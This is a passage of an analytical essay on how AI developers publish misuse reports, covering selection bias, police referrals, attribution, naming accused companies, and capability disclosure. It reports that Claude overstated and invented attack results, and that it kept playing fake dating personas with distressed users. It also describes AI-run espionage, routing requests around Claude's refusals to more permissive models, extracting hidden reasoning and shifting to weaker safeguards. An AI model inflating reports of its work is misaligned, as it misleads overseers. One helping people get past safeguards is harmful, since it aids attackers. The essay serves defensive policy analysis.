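Scale is harder to judge, because offenders exaggerate. OpenAI's latest threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), covers the Russian front organisation in Latin America and an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists to place articles. OpenAI rated the Russian operation five on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating it has given so far, because of evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly as a result. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that the operators' internal reports appeared to use misleading calculations to inflate their success. A developer that took its figures from the offenders' conversations would repeat the exaggeration.

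A case is useful to defenders if they would do something differently after reading about it. A list of fake websites is useful because companies can block them, whereas the news that criminals write emails with AI is not. Even a failed attempt can be useful, because defenders who know what attackers want to build have some time to prepare. For example, Google reported that a China-linked group had used Gemini to design an automated tool for breaking into networks but had not got beyond trying to build it.

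Several ordinary cases may together show a pattern. One theft of a customer's key to an AI service may not deserve a public report. But Anthropic found that several separate groups were stealing such keys and running their attacks at the customers' expense, which every customer should know.

Usefulness should carry the most weight, because a developer will be tempted to publish novel or large cases anyway for the headlines. The developer should apply the same criteria to cases it noticed late or handled badly, since otherwise its reports will describe only successes.

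### What 832 banned accounts show about selection

Cases chosen in this way are bound to be unusual. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues give some idea of how unusual such cases are in their analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched its methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact.

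GTG-1002, which Anthropic had announced on its own, scored 100. The average was 46.8.

The published cases also differ from the 832 accounts in how offenders used AI. In most of the operations in the September 2026 report, AI carried out or directed parts of the attack itself. Among the 832 accounts, the most common use was preparation, with 574 (69%) using Claude to develop malware or other tools for an attack. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. The comparison is rough, because the two periods only partly overlap and an AI system can direct an attack without lateral movement. But someone who read only the threat reports would probably overestimate how often AI operated inside a victim's network.

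The 832 accounts are not a random sample either. Anthropic detected and banned the users, and the researchers then kept only the accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue. An account banned after one crude request may not have left enough detail. The study therefore probably omits many of the clumsiest offenders, as well as any who were skilful enough to escape notice. It doesn't give the total number of bans, so readers can't work out what share the 832 represent.

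Selection can also create the appearance of a trend. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this. Suppose, for example, that 300 serious and 600 minor offenders use a model in each half-year. In the first half, the company catches 100 serious offenders and 200 minor ones, so a third of its cases are serious. In the second, it gets better at detecting serious offenders and catches 250 of them and 200 minor ones. Serious cases now make up 56% of its cases, although the offenders have not changed. The researchers also saw more use of techniques that attackers need after they have broken in. This suggests a real change, but better detection of serious offenders could also explain the increase.

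Readers can infer from a notable case that something is possible, that at least one group has tried it, and roughly how. They can't tell how common it is, whether it is increasing, or which company's models are safest. A developer that publishes many cases may have more offenders or better investigators. The absence of cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the period its September report covered. Anthropic points to the models' safeguards, but having fewer users or failing to detect misuse could produce the same result.

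When developers publish notable cases, they could reduce the problem by also explaining how they chose them and reporting how many accounts they banned for each kind of misuse. Such statistics need not expose anyone. Guru and colleagues anonymised their data so that readers could not identify the users.

### Periodic reports and single-case announcements

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish series of reports, but they differ in timing and content.

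| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Collections about every four months from June 2025 to June 2026, with shorter posts in August and October 2026 | March, August and November 2025, then September 2026 | 8 September and 16 November 2026, ten weeks apart |
| Latest issue | October 2026: two influence operations | September 2026: seven areas of harm, including cyber attacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse | November 2026: mainly cyber attacks, with findings from the third quarter |
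| Main evidence | Activity on its own service, compared with websites and social media | Activity on its own service, compared with outside reports | Misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools, and investigations of break-ins |
| Reasons given | To strengthen defences across the internet and expose covert influence operations | A responsibility to disclose misuse, and a wish to help other developers, governments and civil society | To inform defenders, whom its chief analyst urges to adopt automated defences |

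Google has a wider view of cyber attacks than the other two because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. But it also sells security products, and its notice of the November issue, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promotes one called AI Threat Defense. This gives Google an interest in how alarming the findings sound, though it doesn't make them wrong.

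A regular series of reports can include what investigators have not found. In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. In November, it reported that it had identified, for the first time, attackers using AI to find and exploit software flaws without human involvement, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). Because Google had mentioned the earlier lack of cases, readers can tell roughly when its assessment changed. A company that announced only striking cases would probably never have mentioned that it had found none.

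The disadvantage of publishing in a series is delay. Anthropic's September report covers activity the company stopped as early as December 2025, so the public may have waited nine months to hear about some of it. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate, but a small company that wasn't among them may have learned nothing until September.

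A single-case announcement can come out sooner than a periodic report and explain one operation in more depth. It suits cases in which many unidentified people can still protect themselves. But the developer chooses when to publish it, and one dramatic case may get more attention than it deserves. A developer can do both, announcing urgent cases as they arise and publishing everything else on a fixed schedule. Outsiders will then also notice if a scheduled report doesn't appear.

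### Threats by individual users

When someone tells a chatbot that he wants to shoot his classmates, publication is rarely the right response. The threat is unlikely to be novel, and a report of it wouldn't help other companies block a method of attack. It could also expose someone who is ill, very young or only fantasising. The developer mainly has to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to warn the police or the potential victims.

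The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people and injured about 25 on 10 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, OpenAI's systems had flagged conversations that described scenarios involving gun violence before the company banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police.

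Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which OpenAI staff discussed about ten cases to settle their criteria for referring users to the police. The company was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer far more, while its lawyers argued for users' privacy. The company also worried that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person and their family.

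OpenAI reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but not a teenager in Texas who role-played one with ChatGPT for hours and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as the employees know, the teenager has not hurt anybody. OpenAI had to decide without knowing what he would do, so this outcome doesn't show that the decision was right. Maryland's highest court judged Gansler's statements by the harm that was likely when he spoke, and a decision not to warn the police should be judged the same way. The map and the pictures made the Texas case much more worrying than violent writing alone, because they connected the fantasy to a real place and a weapon.

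After the shooting, OpenAI made several commitments to the Canadian government. O'Leary wrote that the company would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. Mental health and behavioural experts were already helping the company assess difficult cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) set out a policy for all users, under which the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier statement that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

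OpenAI's law enforcement referrals seem to have risen sharply. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's own figure for July to September and points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. If the earlier estimate of 15 to 30 a year is correct and counts the same thing, OpenAI now refers at least as many cases in two weeks as it used to refer in a year. Looser criteria, more users or more violent conversations could explain the increase. The figure doesn't show how many referrals were justified.

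Families' lawyers have alleged that OpenAI feared having to report thousands of cases. But OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, so the number of reports alone is not a decisive objection. Judging violent stories is a greater difficulty because, unlike an image of child abuse, a violent story is usually not itself evidence of a crime, and staff have to guess what its writer intends.

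British Columbia's premier, David Eby, told reporters that companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds for this judgement and called for a national minimum standard, according to CP24 (2026). OpenAI plans to publish regular reports on its referrals from early 2027. To be useful, these would need to include how many accounts its staff reviewed, how many they referred, how quickly they did so, and how often the police found a real danger, all of which OpenAI could publish without identifying users.

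## Writing the misuse report: evidence, names and detail

A developer that publishes a misuse case has to decide how much evidence to include, whom to name, how confidently to say who was responsible, and how much of the offender's method to describe. These choices depend on each other. For example, an accusation against a named company needs stronger evidence than one against an unidentified group, and publishing that evidence may expose a bystander or give criminals useful information.

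In its report of 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed more about some cases than others. It withheld the names of institutions and countries when it suspected dangerous biological research, but it named seven Chinese competitors that it accused of copying Claude and described what some of their customers had typed.

### Evidence that others can use and check

Readers of a threat report can't see the developer's logs, so they have to take much of it on trust. Many security researchers were unwilling to do so when Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 espionage campaign on 13 November 2025. Anthropic had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It also said that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

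Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, so other organisations could not search their networks for the group. He also suspected that existing defences would catch the attacks, since the attackers had relied largely on freely available hacking tools. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else does. One reason for doubt, which Anthropic itself had reported, was that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

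Nobody outside Anthropic could check the figure of 80 to 90%, and it is hard to interpret. If a model runs ninety scans and a person makes ten decisions about whom to attack and what to steal, the model has done 90% of the steps, but it would be odd to say it ran 90% of the operation. Anthropic should have explained what it counted.

Anthropic's announcement originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and added a note about the error. The original rate was perhaps a thousand times too high. Anthropic was right to correct it openly, but the correction did not address the missing indicators.

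A developer can have good reasons to leave indicators out of a report. Indicators may identify a victim or show attackers which of their servers investigators have found, and they go out of date when attackers switch infrastructure. If the developer says which of these reasons applies, readers will be less likely to suspect that it lacks evidence.

The September 2026 report is much better in this respect. It lists network addresses for several hacking cases, and for some it also lists malware names, domains or the chat groups where thieves collected stolen data. It handles one fraud case especially well. A China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps it advertised as fully human, and in two weeks they talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic published the apps' brand names, which users can recognise, and the web domains, which companies can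 block. It privately gave Apple and Google the details that only an app store could use, such as the identities of the publishers' accounts.

However, indicators can't support every kind of claim. Anthropic also described thieves who took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and wrote that AI agents did nearly all the work. A list of addresses helps the victims find the thieves but doesn't show how much the AI did. To support that claim, a developer could publish its counting method or let an independent researcher inspect a sample of the logs in confidence.

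A misuse report can also cite outside evidence. Anthropic noted that two months earlier Microsoft had described one group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. In a case of Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, Anthropic credited the investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, who had supplied the original tip and independently confirmed who was involved.

### Saying how sure you are

An attribution usually combines several claims: who used the accounts, where they were, whom they worked for and what they wanted. The evidence may be strong for one and weak for another, so each needs its own statement of confidence.

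Anthropic did this well in a case involving software for a swarm of attack drones. It assessed that the users were a small freelance team in Russia, not a state body. The team claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and other sources, which Anthropic said it could not verify. In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It named the agency but said it could not confirm who had paid for the articles and had found no evidence that a government directed them.

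Other attributions are vaguer. Anthropic described its conclusions about one group of Russian-speaking hackers as "consistent with" public reporting that linked them to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group. The phrase is weak because the same evidence could also be consistent with other explanations. Readers also can't tell whether Anthropic reached its conclusion independently. If it partly adopted the conclusion from others, its agreement with them adds little.

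Developers should also define their terms. American intelligence agencies use "likely" to express how probable a claim is, and "high confidence" to express how good the evidence for a judgement is. The two can differ, as when an analyst has high confidence that a fair coin has only an even chance of landing heads. If a developer uses the phrases interchangeably, readers can't tell which it means.

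A developer should also keep the wording of its accusations consistent. In November 2025 Anthropic had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind GTG-1002. In September 2026 it called the same operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". It may have become less sure, or the writer may have chosen a looser phrase. If a developer changes its mind about an accusation, it should say so.

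Claims about motive need the most care. Anthropic suggested that the electronics company Xiaomi may have launched and extended a free trial of an AI model to collect foreign developers' conversations and use them to copy Claude. Its evidence was that most of the copying began just as the trial was ending. But companies often use free trials to attract customers, and Xiaomi could have thought of using the conversations this way only later. The timing was worth reporting, but by suggesting a motive, Anthropic added an accusation that the timing does not establish.

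### Withholding names: the biology cases

Anthropic's biology section describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could help someone make a biological weapon. In one, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more harmful. The researchers seemed to be civilians, but the work would be done at a military institute. Such research can help develop vaccines as well as weapons. In two other cases, researchers were designing toxins or venom-like molecules, largely for medical purposes.

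Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and said it also withheld the biological agents and techniques. It said that the people were working scientists, that it was not claiming they intended harm, and that identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's threat intelligence lead, told *The New York Times* that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but that a military institution's involvement was concerning.

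This restraint largely addresses the fourth question adapted from the rules for prosecutors: whom does a statement condemn without a hearing? Anthropic knew the users had evaded its regional restrictions, but it did not know whether anyone was making a weapon. If it had named a scientist, that person could have lost their career over an inference.

The section clearly describes how Anthropic banned accounts, worked with partners to take down a network that had evaded its regional blocks, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. It also reports facts that reflect poorly on Anthropic, which a company writing only an advertisement would have left out. The operator of one platform regained access within days of a ban, and Claude then wrote much of the code that let the platform send requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. In another case, Claude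 Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

The report also had a clear and proper purpose, which was to show governments and other developers a kind of risk that, as far as Anthropic knew, no company had publicly documented from its own platform. Anthropic used the cases to argue that developers should offer advanced biological abilities only to users they have vetted. A report can reasonably argue for a policy if readers can see how far the evidence supports it. Anthropic helped readers judge this by reporting that a 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

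Some details don't fit the promise of anonymity. Anthropic said it was withholding the agents, but it named chikungunya, avian influenza and the orthopoxviruses. The Next Web repeated that the company had withheld the agents, then mentioned chikungunya a few lines later. Perhaps Anthropic meant that it was withholding particular strains. Naming the virus is defensible, because readers can't judge how worrying the work is without knowing which virus it involves. But few military institutes are likely to be studying any given virus, so a specialist may guess which institute was involved. A developer should say exactly what it has withheld, and check whether the remaining details together identify someone.

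Anonymity also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the research was routine, and the people concerned can't defend it without identifying themselves. A developer could reduce this problem by confidentially showing the full evidence to a few independent biosecurity experts and publishing their opinions, including any disagreement. It could also choose a milder heading than "biological misuse" for work that it does not claim anyone meant to misuse.

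Anthropic took less care in a hacking case elsewhere in the report. It described two of the hackers as undergraduates at a university in China, and named the province and their school within the university. It also named a security company where one of them had been an intern and another where that student was looking for a job. Classmates could probably work out who that student was. Anthropic did not accuse the two companies of anything, but their names now appear beside an allegation of espionage. The details suggest a link between student hackers and China's security industry, which is of public interest, but Anthropic could have made that point without naming the school or the companies.

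### Naming competitors: the distillation cases

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a powerful "teacher" model and trains a smaller "student" model to imitate its answers. This is a normal technique that developers often use on their own models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and it accuses Chinese companies of covertly distilling the model on an industrial scale through networks of fake accounts.

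Lichtenberg (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of secretly training rival models on Claude. The September report added Alibaba, Xiaomi, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and SenseTime, and Anthropic attributed the campaigns to specific companies with high confidence. Anthropic also made a new kind of accusation. It said that Moonshot had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi, and that DeepSeek had also rerouted customers' requests.

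Anthropic gave totals for five of the seven companies. The last column below shows the daily average for each, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
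| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot looks like a bigger offender than DeepSeek by total exchanges, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. How Anthropic divided the traffic between companies is also unclear. It found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies bought access through the same resellers. A count of exchanges also doesn't show what happened to the answers. Anthropic said that Moonshot had saved "at least a portion" of the rerouted exchanges for training, which doesn't specify how much.

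The Alibaba figure should also be compared with an earlier one. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. If both totals are right, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covered. That increase is possible, since Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may also have found older traffic that it had missed, or changed how it attributed traffic. The September report doesn't reconcile the figures, and it describes the accounts differently, with more than 3,500 in use at the peak and a pool of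 nearly 5,000 that Anthropic banned.

It is nevertheless easy to argue for naming the companies. Moonshot's customers can't protect themselves from secret rerouting unless they know Moonshot is involved. If Anthropic had accused "a Chinese lab" without naming it, it would have cast suspicion on innocent Chinese labs too. Large companies also have press officers and lawyers, so they can answer an accusation much more easily than a scientist or a student. Anthropic also had direct evidence, because the traffic it reported was on its own service.

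Anthropic also had much to gain. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, notes that unauthorised distillation could help rivals undercut Anthropic as it prepares to go public. In the June letter, Anthropic had asked Congress to penalise the Chinese labs responsible, close loopholes that give them access to advanced American chips, and make it easier for American labs to share information. Readers therefore have more reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, but the distillation section has no list of indicators like those in the hacking cases.

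Naming a company may also harm it. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reported that Alibaba's American shares fell about 2.7% on the day the June letter became public. Its Hong Kong shares fell 4.4% the next day, while an index of technology companies fell 1.6%. The accusation may not have caused these falls, since Alibaba was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had listed it as a Chinese military company. One analyst expected little damage to Alibaba's reputation.

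Naming the companies therefore passes the four-question test, but parts of the accusation do not. Anthropic should have explained how it assigned traffic to each company and shown the totals on a common basis. It also wrote that the companies' handling of users' data was "likely inconsistent with privacy laws", without saying which laws. This is close to an opinion about guilt, which prosecutors have to avoid before a trial. Describing the rerouting would have let readers and regulators draw their own conclusions.

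### What the accused companies replied

Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request outside normal business hours, according to NDTV Profit. Alibaba had not answered a Chinese newspaper's questions about the earlier accusation when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered it in June. The article quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called such allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back China's technology. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

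The Chinese government has answered more fully, but it was replying to US agencies rather than to Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that on 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the ministry called the charge groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and said that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models too.

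The ministry has a point about double standards. Music publishers are suing Anthropic, alleging that it copied song lyrics without permission to train Claude, and Anthropic argues that this was fair use. But defending distillation in general doesn't rebut the allegations about fake accounts and secret rerouting, which would be objectionable even if anyone were free to distil Claude.

Independent evidence is limited. In July, before the report appeared, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who saw a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models. Anthropic has since supplied much more detail, though outsiders can't check most of it. Just Security notes that OpenAI and Google described similar extraction attempts in February, which makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but both companies also compete with the Chinese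 labs. The US agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them.

Anthropic's report doesn't include a response from any of the seven companies. A developer should normally send a company the main allegations against it a few days before publication and publish a summary of its reply, as newspapers do. The reply might reveal a mistake, for instance that a reseller used the company's name without permission. Once the developer has banned the accounts, the company will rarely learn much from seeing the allegations early.

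### Quoting users' conversations

The rerouting gave Anthropic access to conversations that people had meant to have with other companies' models, and Anthropic published descriptions of several. One of Moonshot's customers, probably connected with the Chinese military, had uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. An engineer had revealed passwords and internal code while building a system for a state-owned company. A technology company using DeepSeek had exposed its plans for an important AI programme, and another DeepSeek customer, who was working with data from a Russian defence agency, had exposed passwords for a government database.

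These examples show readers why secret rerouting matters. They may have been especially effective in China, where Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) put the leak of Chinese users' data in its headline. The surveillance is also of public interest in itself. Anthropic named none of the customers.

Even so, most of the details fail the second and fourth questions. Anthropic could have told readers that the rerouted requests included passwords, confidential business plans, and police and military data. It did not need to mention the city, describe where the cameras stood, or say what the engineer was building. The engineer could not have known that the files would reach an American company, but the employer or the police may not be sympathetic, and they could ask Moonshot to identify the customer. Anthropic withheld details in the biology section because identifying people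 could expose them to harm, and the same reason applied here.

Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether Moonshot had informed the customers, and it doesn't mention warning them itself. Anyone whose working password had leaked needed to change it. An American company may reasonably decline to help a Russian defence agency secure its database, but it has little reason not to warn a private technology company or the hundreds of Xiaomi users whose names and contact details Anthropic saw.

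A developer's terms usually settle whether its staff may read a suspicious conversation, but they are less clear about whether the company may publish it. In late 2025, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use conversations to investigate breaches of its rules. The company could also disclose personal data to third parties when necessary for purposes such as protecting someone's safety, preventing fraud or enforcing its terms. A warning to a bank or the police clearly fits these purposes, but a public report fits them less well because it can usually achieve its aim without personal data.

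Moonshot's customers had not accepted even these terms. They had an agreement with Moonshot, and whoever opened the fake accounts had one with Anthropic. Without the customers' consent, Anthropic can justify describing their conversations only by the public's need to know, which justifies much less detail than consent would.

Quotation is easier to justify when the words come from the person who broke the rules. It can be fairer than paraphrase because readers can judge the meaning for themselves. For example, a Russian procurement manager used Claude to write briefings about buying European goods through other countries, and Anthropic quoted the manager's description of one such country as a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". The phrase shows that the manager understood the purpose of the route, and it reveals nothing private.

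Developers should quote only words that show the misconduct, and should check that a search engine can't connect those words with a person. They should normally paraphrase what victims and bystanders wrote, as Anthropic did in the dating-app case. Anthropic reported that some users had told the invented personalities about serious illness or acute distress, and that Claude had stayed in character. This was embarrassing for the company, but it reported what had happened and did not quote the users.

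Developers could also say in their terms of service that they may publish short, anonymous extracts from accounts they ban for serious misuse. Few users would object, and those who did would at least know about the policy in advance.

### Describing the method

A report can often explain how to recognise an attack without explaining how to carry it out. For example, a company can tell its staff never to enter a login code from a stranger, even on a genuine login page, without seeing the software that the attackers used to send the codes. More detail is reasonable once someone has fixed the weakness, or if the method is already well known among criminals.

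Anthropic is less cautious in its distillation section. It outlines how Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered reasoning that Claude normally hides from users, and adds that it was still introducing stronger defences. The companies it accused already knew the technique, but other people may not have. Other developers with similar systems needed a warning, but Anthropic could have sent it privately before publishing the outline.

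A report can also help offenders by revealing which safeguards are weak. In the avian influenza case, Anthropic named the older Claude models the researcher had been able to use. It argued that these models were too limited to provide much uplift, which reduces the danger but doesn't make the names necessary. In another case, it wrote that Zhipu's staff had given up on Anthropic's new Fable model and moved to an older Claude model and another company's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. This detail shows would-be offenders where to try next. It also makes Fable look good, so an editor should have asked whether readers needed to know it.

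### One accusation, written twice

Suppose that a developer has banned 14 accounts for writing about 6,000 hotel reviews in the voices of invented guests. Payment records connect nine of the accounts to a small marketing agency, Brightwater Reach (an invented name). The developer doesn't know who typed the requests, how many of the reviews appeared online, or whether the hotels knew about them. The agency's owner also used one of the accounts to ask about treatment for depression. A bad report might read:

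> Our industry-leading safeguards have smashed a massive fraud by Brightwater Reach, a crooked marketing agency. Its owner, who also asked our model for help with his depression, flooded travel sites with 6,000 fake reviews and cheated thousands of holidaymakers.

The developer knows that its model wrote the reviews, but it is guessing that the owner was responsible, that anyone posted them and that they deceived thousands of people. The owner's depression is irrelevant, the first phrase is advertising, and "crooked" condemns the agency before it has had a chance to reply. After asking the agency for its side of the story, the developer could write this instead:

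> Between March and May we banned 14 accounts that had used our model to write about 6,000 hotel reviews by invented guests. Payment records link nine of the accounts to one marketing agency. We think it likely that someone at the agency was involved, but another person may have used its payment card. The agency denies involvement, and no court has tested our conclusion. We are not naming it, because travel sites can remove the reviews without knowing who ordered them. We do not know how many of the reviews appeared online. We have given four travel sites the text so they can search for it. A warning sign for travellers is several guests praising hotels in different cities in almost the same words.

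## Disclosing what a model can dangerously do

A developer reporting that a model can do something dangerous mainly has to decide how much detail to give. A vague warning gives imitators little help, but defenders can't do much with it and sceptics can't check it.

### Four levels of detail

A developer can disclose that a capability exists, how strong it is, how the developer measured it, and how to obtain it. Suppose a developer finds that its model can break into the software that controls water-treatment plants. The statements in this table are invented.

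| Level | What the developer might publish | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "Our model can find and exploit unknown flaws in water-plant software." | Plant operators and governments, who can start to prepare |
| Strength | "It broke into 12 of 40 test systems. Our previous model broke into none." | People deciding how much to spend on defence, and rival developers, who learn what is achievable |
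| Measurement | "Each attempt lasted up to eight hours, without human help, on systems that nobody was monitoring." | Researchers who want to check the claim or test other models |
| Method | The instructions, tools and attack code, or the model itself | Attackers who could not have worked out the method themselves |

Even the first statement helps attackers a little, because they learn that an attempt is worth making and thieves learn which model to steal. But plant operators can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard about. A warning is less useful when the danger is already obvious. For example, warning that a model can write spam adds little if people already know it writes fluent English.

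Sceptics need the third level most. Breaking into 12 of 40 systems is alarming if the systems resemble real plants, and much less so if the testers had switched off the defences. But a full account of the measurement can show attackers how to get the same results, because testers look for the instructions and tools that get the most out of a model, and an attacker would want the same ones. In biology, even the test questions can reveal which steps of a process are hardest.

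Defenders sometimes need the method too, for instance to repeat an attack and confirm that a fix works, but those who do are usually few enough for the developer to contact privately. A developer should therefore normally publish the first two levels, and as much about measurement as it can without giving a recipe. It should share the method only with people who can use it to fix something.

How dangerous a detail is also depends on the reader's skill. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. A scientific insight mainly helps experts who had almost reached it, while code helps less skilled people and a trained model helps those who could not afford to train one.

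### Why software flaws and pathogens differ

Shevlane and Dafoe mainly ask whether publishing a finding helps attackers or defenders more. Publication gives attackers little if they would soon have the knowledge anyway, or if they couldn't use it. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every researcher in a field could use it. They suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

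Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, leads more people to work on a solution, and concerns a problem that has a solution that is cheap and easy to spread.

Coordinated disclosure works well for software flaws because they largely meet these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers can also find many flaws by themselves, so keeping flaws secret protects users less than it seems to.

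The case for publishing findings about pathogens is much weaker. Knowing how to make a virus more dangerous may not help anyone make a vaccine, and for some viruses, such as HIV, scientists had not managed to make one. The case is stronger if researchers can develop a treatment in a reasonable time, but the treatment still has to reach millions of people, which is harder than updating their phones.

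The difference extends beyond computers and biology. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and one of the building's locks. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the habits of computer security, where repairs are cheap, in a field where they are expensive.

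Shevlane and Dafoe think many AI findings resemble the locks. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases. This conclusion applies most strongly at the method level, because they mainly discussed papers, code and trained models that readers could reuse. They also left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and holding laboratories to account.

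### A worked example

Suppose a developer's model can attack a widely used product. The numbers here are invented. If the developer says nothing, a few attackers will find the attack on their own and do $3 million of damage a month for a year. If it publishes, defenders will start repairs, but more attackers will use the attack until the repairs are finished. A warning that gives only the first two levels adds $1 million of damage a month. Publishing the full method adds $4 million a month but lets defenders finish a month sooner.

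| Repair | What the developer publishes | Months to repair | Harm averted | Added harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Warning | 2 | $30 million | $2 million | $28 million |
| Fast | Full method | 1 | $33 million | $4 million | $29 million |
| Slow | Warning | 10 | $6 million | $10 million | −$4 million |
| Slow | Full method | 9 | $9 million | $36 million | −$27 million |

In the first row, for example, the repair prevents ten months of damage at $3 million a month, and the warning adds two months at $1 million.

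Publishing the method is slightly better than publishing only a warning if repairs are fast, but far worse if they are slow. A developer that is unsure how long repairs will take should therefore leave the method out.

More generally, let *b* be the monthly harm without publication, *a* the monthly harm that publication adds, and *R* the number of months defenders take to repair the flaw. The net benefit over a year is *b*(12 − *R*) − *aR*, which is positive if *R* is less than 12*b*/(*a* + *b*). With these numbers, publishing a warning does more good than harm if the repair takes less than nine months, and publishing the full method does so if it takes less than about five. If no repair is possible, as with some pathogens, publication only adds harm.

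Sending the method privately to the people who can make the repair is better for the developer than any option in the table. If nobody leaks it, this averts $33 million of harm in the fast case and $9 million in the slow one, without adding any.

### Telling a coordinator first

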